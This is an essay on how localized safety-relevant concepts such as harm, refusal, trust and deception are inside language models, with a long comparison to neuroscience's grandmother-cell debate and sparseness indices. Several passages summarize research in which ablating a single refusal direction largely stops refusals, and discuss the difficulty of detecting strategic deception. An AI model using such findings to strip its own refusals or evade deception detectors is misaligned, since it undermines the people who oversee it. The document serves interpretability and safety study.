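# How localized are safety-relevant concepts inside language models, and how should sparseness be measured

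## What it means for a concept to be localized in a language model

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody gave any of them a meaning. But researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, find that particular parts respond to particular ideas, such as a place name or a harmful request. A concept is localized if a few parts represent it, and distributed if many parts represent it jointly.

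Published findings differ widely on how localized safety-relevant concepts are. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting at most about one weight in 100,000 to zero sharply reduced the harmful output of several models. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports up to about 100 directions from which a simple classifier could pick out deceptive arguments. These results are compatible because one study counted weights and the other counted directions, using different tests for different concepts. Comparing the results requires accounting for these differences.

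### The parts one could count

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that many interpretability studies use, the list is 4,096 numbers long and passes through 32 layers in sequence. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it, so whatever an early layer adds stays available to later ones.

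Attention heads and feed-forward neurons do the computing inside a layer. Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, a head can carry information from a name to a later "she" that refers to the same person. Feed-forward neurons work on one token at a time. In the simplest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and replaces any negative result with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation, and the neuron adds a fixed pattern to the stream in proportion to it. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads and 14,336 neurons per layer, or 1,024 heads and about 459,000 neurons in total.

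The weights are the multipliers in all these sums. Training sets their values, which then stay the same for any input text, while activations change with every token. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights, so even one in 100,000 of them is about 80,000 weights.

Heads, neurons and weights are parts of a model that can be listed, unlike directions and features. A direction combines many activations into one number by multiplying each by a coefficient and adding the results. Geometrically, the 4,096 activations fix a point in a space with 4,096 axes, and a direction is another axis through that space, at any angle. There are infinitely many such axes, so a count of directions means little without a rule for when two of them are distinct. A common rule requires them to be perpendicular, which limits the count to 4,096 for this model.

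Features come from a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which researchers train to approximate the stream as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction plus a rule for how active it is on a given token. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of 16,384 features for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, whose stream holds only 3,584 numbers. The approximation missed about a fifth of the original stream, measured by squared error. Features are estimates of what a model contains, so errors in those estimates also affect any count of features.

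### Superposition: more concepts than neurons

Superposition is the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. It is the usual reason given for using a dictionary with more entries than there are neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) set out the idea using very small networks built for the purpose.

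Two neurons and three concepts are enough to see how it works. Take a sheet of graph paper and let the horizontal axis be the activation of neuron 1 and the vertical axis that of neuron 2. (Negative values are allowed here.) Any state of the pair is then a point on the sheet. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, place three colours on it:

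- red is an arrow to the right, ending at (1, 0);
- green points up and to the left, ending at (−0.5, 0.87);
- blue points down and to the left, ending at (−0.5, −0.87).

The three arrows are 120 degrees apart. The reading for each colour is how far the point lies along that colour's arrow, with negative values counted as zero. If only red is present, the point is (1, 0), which lies 1 along red and −0.5 along both green and blue, so the readings are 1 for red and 0 for the other two. The same method works for green alone and blue alone, so two neurons can represent three concepts without error when only one is present at a time.

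Concepts interfere with each other when they occur together. Red and green at full strength put the point at (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each drops from 1 to 0.5. All three colours at full strength cancel to (0, 0), which is also the point for no colour, so no method of reading can tell those two cases apart. The arrangement therefore depends on few concepts being active at once, which seems a fair assumption for text, since a sentence about tax law has nothing to do with most of what a model has learned. For larger networks with *d* neurons and *n* concepts, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a simple readout can recover which concepts are active if their directions are suitably arranged and the number of active concepts stays below the order of √*d* for any combination, or *d*/log *n* for nearly all random combinations.

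In the drawing, neuron 1 responds to all three colours, and its value is −0.5 for both green and blue. Switching neuron 2 off leaves red unchanged but makes green and blue indistinguishable. No neuron represents only green, even though green has a definite direction.

However, a neuron that responds to several concepts is not proof of superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. Two concepts start out aligned with the axes of two neurons, one each, and both concept directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both concepts, but the directions are still perpendicular, so neither concept interferes with the other. The number of neurons per concept has risen from one to two only because the basis, the set of axes in which the activations are written, has changed.

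The evidence for real networks is less direct because nobody knows the true list of concepts in advance. One sign is that representations are additive. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image network's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the network's activations for a picture of both.

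### Signal, need and sufficiency

Even after we agree on which parts of a model to consider, "this component carries the concept" can mean that the component's activity indicates the concept is present, that the component is necessary for the related behaviour, or that it is enough to produce that behaviour.

A probe measures signal. To build one, a researcher runs the model on labelled examples, say 500 honest answers and 500 deceptive ones, records the activations at a chosen place, and fits a weighted sum of them that is high for one label and low for the other. The probe is then scored on examples kept out of the fitting. A high score may only mean that the probe has memorized which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, a control task with random labels. If the probe does just as well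 on that task, its score comes from its own capacity. Low scores can mislead too. Shi and colleagues give an example with two rare concepts at opposite ends of a single axis. No linear probe can account for more than half the variance in either concept, but a readout that handles positive and negative values separately recovers both almost perfectly.

A part of a model is necessary for a concept if the model can no longer use the concept without it. Researchers test this by ablation. They hold a neuron at zero or at its average, subtract whatever lies along a direction in the residual stream, or permanently set a weight to zero, which is called pruning. A failure after ablation is weak evidence on its own, because a model with enough parts removed fails at everything. A fair test also checks that unrelated abilities survive the ablation and compares the result with removing a random set of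 the same size.

A component is enough for a behaviour if activating it produces the behaviour where it would not otherwise occur, or if restoring it in a damaged model brings the behaviour back. The common test is steering, or adding a direction to the stream while the model runs. "Enough" here means enough given the rest of the model. Orgad and colleagues state that their weights are needed but not enough on their own, because the model collapses when all the other weights are set to zero.

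An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A small mail filter has four neurons. Neurons A, B and C are active when a message is a scam and inactive otherwise, and neuron D is active on every message. The filter prints a warning if D and at least one of B and C are active. Nothing later in the filter uses A.

| Neuron | Signals a scam | Needed for the warning | Enough to trigger it |
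|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | no | yes |
| C | yes | no | yes |
| D | no | yes | no |

The number of neurons that carry "scam" depends on the criterion. Three qualify by signal, one by necessity, and two by sufficiency. The one neuron the filter can't work without holds no information about scams, and a probe would rate A, which is useless to the filter, as highly as B. Whether a neuron counts as necessary also depends on the test, because removing B or C alone has no effect, but removing both stops the warnings.

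The features that track a concept most closely are not always the ones that most affect a model's answers. Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions falsely, then ranked its sparse autoencoder features in two ways: by how closely each lined up with a truth probe, and by how much the model's choice between "True" and "False" depended on it. The top 100 of the two rankings had only 12 features in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13 percent of statements with 16 features removed and 27 percent with 54. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe list flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The difference held but shrank, to 12 percent against 8.5, when they ranked the features on half the data and tested them on the other half. In one test of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from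 "True" to "False" regardless of which was correct, so the flips did not make the model honest.

A direction can also carry a signal for a concept without being sufficient to control the related behavior, at least in tests so far. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout recovered the truth with no errors, but adding small amounts of that direction to the stream did not steadily raise or lower how often the model answered truthfully. By contrast, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that chat models largely stopped refusing when the experimenters removed one direction, and refused harmless requests when they added it.

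Shi and colleagues use a finer scale with six levels. It ranges from the claim that some decoder does better than a guess made without the activations to an account that predicts the model's behavior in situations the account wasn't fitted to. Most of the evidence about safety concepts is at the lower and middle levels. The count of deception directions in Boxo and colleagues concerns signal, and the pruning result of Orgad and colleagues concerns need.

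### Which concept, exactly

A single concept name can also cover several different things. "Harm" covers recognizing that a request is harmful, refusing it, explaining what is wrong with it, and writing the harmful text, and models can represent these separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined two token positions, the end of the user's instruction and the end of the whole prompt. Harmful requests that the model accepted grouped with other harmful requests at the first position but with accepted requests at the second. Zhao and colleagues also asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at no.

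Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a matching split in the open model OLMo-3. Ablating the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25 percent to zero, while the model's score on moral judgment hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). Orgad and colleagues found that the ability to produce harmful text is also separable. Their pruned models could mostly still recognize and explain harm, but pruning also made them inclined to refuse such questions, so the researchers had to bypass the refusals to observe this ability. The figure of one weight in 100,000 therefore applies to producing harmful text and does not show how localized the recognition of harm is.

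Trust can similarly mean judging a text trustworthy or relying on a person. *Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) studied the first, using 1,400 personal accounts of purchases that readers had rated for trustworthiness. In each of three models, a probe on the best single attention head distinguished high-rated from low-rated accounts with 62 to 67 percent accuracy. This is a weak signal, even though these were the best of many heads.

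In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) studied reliance. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone else does, and distinguish it from the perceived ability, benevolence and integrity that might justify it. If a user says the backup is finished, an assistant can rely on that claim or do the job in a way that doesn't depend on it. Both replies are helpful, so distrust here is not refusal. Steering could both increase and decrease this reliance in all six models they tried. It worked on both the user's words and the assistant's reply, but the steering directions for the two were not very similar, which suggests that even this narrower concept may have more than one part. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026) instead examines the idea of trust itself, and measures how close its vector lies to those of related ideas in the older model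 GPT-J-6B.

Deception is the hardest of these concepts to define. A model can say something false by mistake, or on request when the correct answer is available to it, without aiming to deceive anyone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) reserve "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to give someone a false belief to achieve something. They draw on levels of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead as a reflex when threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, and would play differently against an opponent who thought otherwise. Only the bluff is strategic, and distinguishing it from a reflex requires experiments that vary what the other party believes.

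Deceptive output alone doesn't show that the system producing it intended to deceive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a system in which coin tosses choose between "will" and "will not" in a statement about insider trading. Some tosses produce text that works as a deception, though a coin has no intent. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their data. They obtained deceptive text by asking models to argue for wrong answers, and such text may not capture true deception. Their directions may instead track arguing for the wrong option as instructed, which is worth detecting but is a different concept.

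Strategic deception may also have no component of its own. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* points out that "deceptive" describes a system in terms of beliefs and aims, while interpretability describes mechanisms, and the two need not match one to one. A chess program that searches ahead can be said to know that one move beats another, but that knowledge lies in the search process, and no single variable stores it. The essay proposes looking for the abilities that strategic deception probably draws on, including a model of the user's beliefs, a model of the system's own situation, and the pursuit of a goal over time. Some of these abilities may be localized even if deception as a whole is not.

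## The debate in neuroscience: single cells, small groups or whole populations

Neuroscientists asked whether a concept has its own nerve cells long before anyone asked the same question about the components of language models. (Nerve cells are called "cells" below to distinguish them from a language model's neurons.) One extreme view is that a brain recognizes a familiar person through cells that do nothing else. The opposite view is that recognition depends on a pattern across a whole population of cells, each of which helps represent many people.

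### From gnostic units to cardinal cells

In 1967, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski argued that the brain has dedicated cells, which he called gnostic units, that each respond to one whole, such as a face or a small object. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had already found cells in the first visual area of the cortex that respond to a line at one angle, and cells in later areas that respond to combinations of features. Konorski reasoned that people notice faces and small objects rather than lines and edges, so he expected to find gnostic units at the top of this hierarchy. He also had clinical evidence that brain damage can remove one kind of recognition and spare others. A few years later, Charles Gross and colleagues found cells in the temporal lobe of monkeys that respond to faces.

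The term "grandmother cell" comes from a joke Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT about a fictional surgeon who cuts out all of the several thousand cells that represent a patient's mother. The patient loses the concept, and the surgeon turns next to the cells for grandmothers. Gross, in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (2002), dates the story to 1967, though others put it around 1969. The term soon came to mean exactly one cell for each concept, although Lettvin's story involved thousands and Konorski expected several for each percept.

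In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow took a position between single-cell and whole-population coding. He proposed that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active cells as possible. An object would activate a handful of very informative "cardinal" cells. This proposal concerns how many cells are active at once and leaves open whether the same cell also helps to represent other things.

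Most face cells turned out to respond to several faces. Together, such cells can still identify a single face. Suppose one cell responds to Ann and Bea, and another to Bea and Cal. If both are active, the face is Bea's. If only the first is active, it is Ann's, and if only the second is active, it is Cal's. By the 1990s most neuroscientists thought the brain worked this way.

### Cells that responded to one actress

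Recordings from people reopened the question. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. Fine wires on the electrodes picked up signals from cells in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

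In a first session, the researchers showed patients about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. For each picture that produced a response, they later showed three to eight different pictures of the same person, landmark, animal or object. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient pressed a key to report whether it contained a face. To count as a response, a unit's activity had to exceed its resting average by five standard deviations and include at least two spikes, the brief electrical pulses that cells use to signal.

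Over 21 sessions, the researchers recorded 993 units: 343 single cells and 650 signals that mixed several cells. Only 132 units responded to at least one picture, and those responded on average to 2.8 percent of the pictures. One unit responded to all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston on her own and to none of the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. It averaged 4.85 spikes for the photographs of her alone and fired almost no spikes at rest.

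In another patient, a unit responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry in her Catwoman costume and her written name, which have no visual feature in common. A third unit responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to the Baha'i Temple, which that patient had mistaken for the opera house, so its activity followed what the patient thought the picture showed.

To test for this kind of invariance, the researchers measured how well each unit's activity separated pictures of its preferred subject from all the others, then repeated the calculation for 99 random groupings of the pictures. For 51 of the 132 responsive units, the real grouping was separated better than all 99 random ones.

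Quian Quiroga and colleagues still denied that they had found one cell per concept. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different subjects, and the next day the Aniston unit responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Half an hour of pictures also covers a tiny part of what a person knows. They argued that if a cell responded to only one thing in the world, they would almost never have found that thing with about 90 pictures.

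### From a small sample to millions of cells

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), used the point about luck to estimate how sparse the responses are. In a table with a row for every cell in the region and a column for every thing the person can recognize, let *a* be the share of squares where the cell responds to the thing. Multiplying *a* by the number of columns gives the average number of things a cell responds to, and multiplying it by the number of rows gives the average number of cells that respond to a thing. An experiment covers only a few dozen rows and about 90 columns, but that is enough to estimate *a*.

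The literal grandmother cell hypothesis, that each thing has exactly one cell, fails because it predicts far too few responses. The region has about a billion cells, so recording from 42 units while showing 88 pictures, the averages in these data, would produce about four responses per million sessions.

A more generous version assumes that each concept has a large group of cells that respond to nothing else. Adults recognize perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 objects, so the chance that a given cell's object is among the 88 pictures is between 0.3 and 0.9 percent. With 42 units, the expected number of responsive units per session is between 0.1 and 0.4, but the observed average was 7.9.

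To get a range for *a*, Waydo and colleagues began by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If a cell responds to *s* of *S* pictures, Bayes' rule turns that flat starting point into the density

(*S* + 1) × C(*S*, *s*) × *a*^*s* × (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *s*),

where C(*S*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* pictures from *S*. For one response to 88 pictures the curve peaks at 1/88, or 1.1 percent. For no responses it peaks at zero, but its mean is still 1.1 percent, because one silent cell is weak evidence. Forty silent cells are much stronger evidence, so the researchers derived a joint version for each session from the number of units that responded and the number of pictures that produced a response.

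They applied it to 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. With a threshold of five standard deviations, the averaged curve had a mean of 0.54 percent and a peak at 0.23 percent. With a looser threshold of three, the mean was 1.2 percent and the peak was at 0.70 percent. They concluded that *a* most likely lies between 0.2 and 1 percent. At 0.54 percent, about 5 million cells would respond to a typical picture, and each cell would respond to about 50 to 150 different things. At 0.23 percent, just over 2 million cells would respond to a typical picture.

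These figures are probably too high. An electrode in a rat's hippocampus has 120 to 140 cells within range, but researchers usually identify only one to five of them, so most cells are not counted. The patients also saw familiar people and places, which may activate more cells than unfamiliar ones. Waydo and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper bound. However, some silent units may have nothing to do with recognizing objects, and including them would bias the figures downward. Leaving out half of the silent units raised the mean to 0.9 percent.

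The assumption that all cells share one value of *a* is harder to defend. If *a* is 0.54 percent for every cell, the model predicts 15.9 responsive units and 17.9 effective pictures in a typical session, but the experiments found 7.9 and 16.4. About half the expected number of units responded to nearly the expected number of pictures, so some cells probably respond much more readily than others.

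Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* (2006), reanalysed the earlier recordings using two populations of cells instead of one. In their fit, fewer than 5 percent of the cells belong to a distributed code, and the rest respond so rarely that they could represent 100,000 categories or more, each with its own dedicated cells. The average value of *a* would then describe neither population. Their analysis leaves room for dedicated groups of cells, but it doesn't support a single cell per concept, because nobody would find such a cell in a sample of 1,400 from a billion.

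### Bowers against Plaut and McClelland

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended the idea of dedicated cells in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009). His version is narrower than the one most critics attack. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he explains that it applies only to familiar categories, such as well-known people, objects and words. A cell responds most strongly to one category and may respond weakly to similar ones. Recognition happens when the cell's activity passes a threshold.

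Weak responses need not count against this view. In a model of reading that James McClelland and David Rumelhart published in 1981, each word has one unit. The input "blur" strongly activates the unit for "blur" and partly activates the unit for "blue", but nobody would conclude that the "blue" unit represents both words. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a cell that responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. By the same reasoning, Bowers can call it a Winfrey cell despite its weaker response to Goldberg.

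In 2010, Plaut and McClelland replied in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* that Bowers had conflated activity with knowledge. In the reading model, the word "time" activates four letter units that each serve many other words, so activity at the letter level is distributed. But the knowledge that "time" is a word lies in the connections of a single word unit, and if that unit is removed, the model can no longer recognize the word. Bowers makes a claim about where knowledge lies, but his evidence comes from recordings of activity. The same gap exists in language models between a probe's score, which is based on activity, and an ablation, which tests what the model loses when a part is removed.

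Plaut and McClelland also doubted what the recordings showed. In one monkey experiment, a single cell out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces. If the other 849 cells represent faces the monkey never saw, as a defender of dedicated cells could suppose, then the selective cell might also have responded to some of those faces. Bowers had suggested that the 50 to 150 things in Waydo's estimate might all be views of one person. Plaut and McClelland replied that if a cell that responds to 0.2 percent of things responds to just one thing, the person knows only 500 things.

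Their main objection concerned what counts as one thing. A piece of toast that Bowers ate one morning was presumably new to him, so he can't already have had a cell for it. He could have had a cell for toast in general, but that cell wouldn't distinguish buttered toast from burnt toast, and sometimes the difference matters. If every remembered piece has its own cell and many of these cells jointly recognize a new piece, the knowledge is again spread over many cells.

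Bowers replied that McClelland needs a cell for a particular tulip only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip cell is enough, and active cells lower in the visual system supply the detail. This answers the objection that a brain has too few cells, because people have far fewer familiar categories than experiences. It also concedes that every level below the last may be distributed. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity* (Rey, Gori and colleagues, 2020) proposes a similar arrangement for memory, in which cells in the medial temporal lobe largely lack sensory detail and the outer cortex supplies it. The remaining dispute is whether the final stage has dedicated cells.

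### Rolls's evidence for sparse distributed codes

Edmund Rolls thinks the brain does not rely on grandmother cells, which would each respond to only one person or object. His *Cortical coding* (2017) reviews decades of recordings, mostly from macaques, in which cells respond to different stimuli to different degrees. A typical face cell fires fast for a few faces, less for others and hardly at all for most. In one experiment with 14 cells and 68 images, the average sparseness was 0.65 on an index where a cell that responded to one image would score 0.015 and a cell that responded equally to all would score 1. Subtracting the cells' resting activity lowered the average to 0.33. At least ten times as many cells in the area responded to none of the images, so the true value is lower still. Rolls concedes that one of those cells could be a grandmother cell, though he has never found one.

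His second argument is based on how information grows as cells are added. Identifying one face out of 20 takes 4.3 bits, and a single cell supplied about 0.34 bits on average. The total grew roughly in proportion to the number of cells until it approached 4.3 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of faces a population can tell apart, so that number grew exponentially with the number of cells, whereas it would grow by only one per cell if each cell were dedicated to a single face.

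Rolls's tests also indicate what evidence would change his mind. The distribution of a grandmother cell's firing rates would have two separate peaks, a large one at zero and a small one at a much higher rate, whereas the distributions for the cells he studied decline smoothly. A grandmother cell would also carry a lot of information about one stimulus and almost none about the rest.

When Chang and Tsao reported in 2017 that about 200 cells in monkeys jointly encode human faces, Bowers objected that the faces were unfamiliar to the animals and that no theory predicts dedicated cells for strangers. *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, by Bowers, Martin and Gale, repeats the objection. It would count against his view if a thorough search with familiar faces, objects or words found that every cell contributes to recognizing several of them. *Distributed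 Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* reports distributed coding across 721 cells from 24 people, but it covers five broad categories and so provides little evidence about how the brain encodes individual people or objects.

Plaut and McClelland's view is harder to refute with recordings. They hold that networks learn whatever degree of sparseness a task requires, so a very sparse code is consistent with their view. By their own distinction, strong evidence against it would be a person who lost the ability to recognize one thing, and nothing else, after the removal of one cell or a small dedicated group of cells.

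Collins and Jin suggest asking whether the things that activate a cell are related. Aniston and Kudrow co-starred in *Friends*, so a cell that responds to both might represent the show. But a broad enough concept can cover almost any pair, so almost any cell would pass this test unless researchers fix the concept in advance.

### Capacity, generalization and damage

Much of the case for distributed codes rests on the number of items they can represent. Given *N* cells that are each either active or inactive, a localist code uses one active cell per item, a sparse distributed code uses a fixed small number *k*, and a dense code allows any combination.

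| | Localist | Sparse distributed | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | *N* | *N*-choose-*k* | 2^*N* |
| Items for *N* = 100, *k* = 5 | 100 | 75,287,520 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Active cells per item | 1 | 5 | 50 on average |
| Active cells that two random items share | 0 | 0.25 on average | 25 on average |

Generalization depends on the overlap shown in the last row. If similar items have overlapping patterns, what the brain learns about one partly carries over to the other. Localist patterns never overlap, so nothing carries over this way. In the sparse code, 77 percent of random pairs share no active cell, so two items that share three or four of their five cells are very probably related. Dense patterns can also overlap more for similar items, but unrelated items share about 25 cells, so learning about one disturbs the others.

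Whether distributed codes degrade gradually under damage, as is usually claimed, depends on how many of the possible patterns are in use. When one cell dies, a localist code loses one item completely and keeps the other 99. In the sparse code, 5 percent of the patterns lose one of their five cells. If all 75 million patterns are in use, the four surviving cells fit 96 different items, so the original item can't be identified. Every item remains identifiable after the loss of any one cell only if no two patterns share four cells, which limits the code to at most 784,245 items. That is about 1 percent of the original capacity, but still thousands of times more than the localist code. In a dense code that uses every pattern, the loss of one cell makes each item indistinguishable from one other. A localist code can also be made more robust by representing fewer items. If its 100 cells are divided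 into 20 groups of five, it represents only 20 items, but each item survives until all five of its cells are gone.

Collins and Jin accept the counting argument but dispute what it applies to. They argue that a brain needs a distributed code to represent any face it might see, but needs labels only for the faces it has stored. Their example has 1,000 input cells, 50 of them active for any one person, and one memory cell per person with equal connections to that person's 50 input cells. The memory cell receives an input of 50 from its person's full pattern, 12.5 from a quarter of that person's features, and 2.5 on average from an unrelated person. With a threshold between 2.5 and 12.5, it responds to a fragment of its person's pattern and almost never to anyone else.

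A dedicated cell can generalize to related inputs if the code that feeds it is distributed, which weakens Rolls's argument that such a cell can't generalize. His objection applies fully only if the brain is localist at every level, and none of his opponents defend that view.

### What carries over to language models

The sampling problem that occupied Waydo and colleagues largely disappears in a language model. Researchers can record all of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on the same text. If 0.54 percent of them responded to some concept, that would be about 2,500 neurons, and one could list them. The other half of the problem remains, because nobody can test a neuron on every possible text. Bowers's group has already applied the neuroscientists' method to artificial networks, and *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* reports that they learn highly selective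 units under a number of conditions. (PDP, or parallel distributed processing, is the tradition of network modelling to which Plaut and McClelland belong.)

Ablation carries over to language models even better. In Lettvin's joke, a surgeon finds and removes every cell for "mother", which no real surgeon could do. In a model, anyone with access to the weights can ablate any set of neurons and then restore them. This lets researchers test where knowledge lies, a question that Plaut and McClelland said recordings of activity could not settle.

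Other parts of the debate do not apply to language models. A model's neuron has no spikes and no resting rate, so it has no natural threshold for "responding" comparable to a cell's jump from near silence to five spikes. Its activation, unlike a cell's firing rate, can also be negative. In Llama 3.1 8B, a strongly negative activation can affect the next computation as much as a strongly positive one, so a count that ignores negative values may make a concept look more localized than it is.

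Brains also have a reason to be sparse that models lack. Spikes use energy, and by one estimate the brain's energy supply allows less than 1 percent of its cells to be active at once. The chips that run a language model normally do the same multiplications whether or not an activation is zero, so if a model's code is sparse, the cause must be its training. One possible explanation comes from Plaut and McClelland, who argue that tasks in which similar inputs need similar outputs favour dense activity, while arbitrary pairings, such as a face and its owner, favour sparse activity because overlapping patterns would be confused. By that reasoning, a model should store a particular person's name more locally than a general judgement such as whether a text is trustworthy.

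## Sparseness indices and what each one measures

To test whether a model stores names more locally than judgements, we need an index, which is a formula that turns a set of responses into one number for how sparse they are. Neuroscientists have several, and their scales don't all run in the same direction. Depending on the index, a score of 0.9 can mean that nearly all units (nerve cells in a brain or neurons in a model) are active, or that almost none are. A constant baseline, negative values and one very large response also affect the indices differently. Two people using different indices can therefore measure the same network correctly and disagree about whether its code is sparse.

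### Few neurons per input, or few inputs per neuron

Population sparseness measures how few neurons respond to one input, and lifetime sparseness measures how few inputs one neuron responds to. In a table of responses with one row per neuron and one column per input, population sparseness describes a column and lifetime sparseness describes a row. The table below uses invented data and gives both as the Treves-Rolls index *a*, which is low when a few values dominate and reaches 1 when all values are equal.

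| | Recipe | Tax form | Scam | Love letter | Lifetime *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Neuron B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Neuron C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Neuron D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Population *a* | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | |

Every column is fairly sparse because neuron A is far more active than the rest, but every row is as dense as possible because each neuron responds equally to every input. Swapping the rows and columns makes all four neurons respond at 9 to one input and at 1 to the others, so lifetime *a* is 0.43 for each neuron and population *a* is 1 for each input.

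The two measures agree if each neuron responds most strongly to a different input, so that A responds at 9 only to the recipe, B only to the tax form, and so on. All rows and columns then score 0.43. But the columns also scored 0.43 in the original table, where neuron A's activity didn't indicate which input was present. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno call a code "pseudosparse" if the same neurons dominate whatever the input (*Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, 2021). A population index alone can't distinguish such a code from one in which different inputs activate different neurons.

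Willmore and Tolhurst (2001) showed that the two measures also differ in practice. They measured the population sparseness of several coding schemes modelled on the visual system in three ways, which agreed closely. They also measured each cell's lifetime kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most responses are close to the average and a few are far from it. Across the schemes, lifetime kurtosis was uncorrelated with population sparseness. Codes built from small striped patches, which resemble what cells in the first visual area respond to, had rather low population sparseness, although researchers had often assumed from their high lifetime kurtosis that few of their units were active at once. Principal components, which are patterns ranked by how much of the variation between images they explain, had the highest population sparseness, probably because the top few respond strongly to almost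 every image, much like neuron A.

Willmore, Mazer and Gallant (2011) tested whether the brain maximizes lifetime sparseness, using recordings from macaque visual areas V1, V2 and V4 while the animals viewed natural images. Lifetime sparseness did not rise from each area to the next, although one might expect it to if the brain were maximizing it. They also showed that high lifetime sparseness need not save energy. For example, if all of a cell's firing rates rise tenfold, its Treves-Rolls index *a* stays the same while the cell uses ten times as many spikes.

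Berkes, White and Fiser point out in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* that average lifetime and population sparseness coincide when units respond independently of each other. Rolls reports close matches in several areas of the macaque brain. The average lifetime and population values of *a* were 0.34 and 0.33 in the hippocampus, and both were 0.81 in the amygdala. These matches are consistent with independence but don't prove it. Researchers should therefore measure how many neurons respond to a harmful request directly, rather than infer it from how selective each neuron is.

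### Seven indices on one example

The next table gives seven indices for ten units, one with a response of 9, one with 3 and eight with 1. It gives each index again after subtracting a baseline of 1 from every response, which leaves 8, 2 and eight 0s. In the formulas, *r* is a unit's response and Σ means a sum over all *N* units. The ranges assume that no response is negative.

| Index | Formula | Range | Sparse end | Raw | Baseline removed |
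|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share above a threshold (here 0) | units above it ÷ *N* | 0 to 1 | low | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Treves-Rolls *a* | (mean of *r*)² ÷ mean of *r*² | 1/*N* to 1 | low | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Rescaled Treves-Rolls *S* | (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − 1/*N*) | 0 to 1 | high | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Kurtosis | mean of (*r* − mean)⁴ ÷ variance² − 3 | −2 to about *N* − 5 | high | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Hoyer | (√*N* − Σ*r* ÷ √Σ*r*²) ÷ (√*N* − 1) | 0 to 1 | high | 0.53 | 0.90 |
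| Gini | 1 − 2Σ(*r*ₖ ÷ Σ*r*) × (*N* − *k* + ½) ÷ *N*, with *r*₁ the smallest response and *r*ₙ the largest | 0 to 1 − 1/*N* | high | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Participation ratio | (Σ*r*)² ÷ Σ*r*², which is *N* × *a* | 1 to *N* | low | 4.1 | 1.5 |

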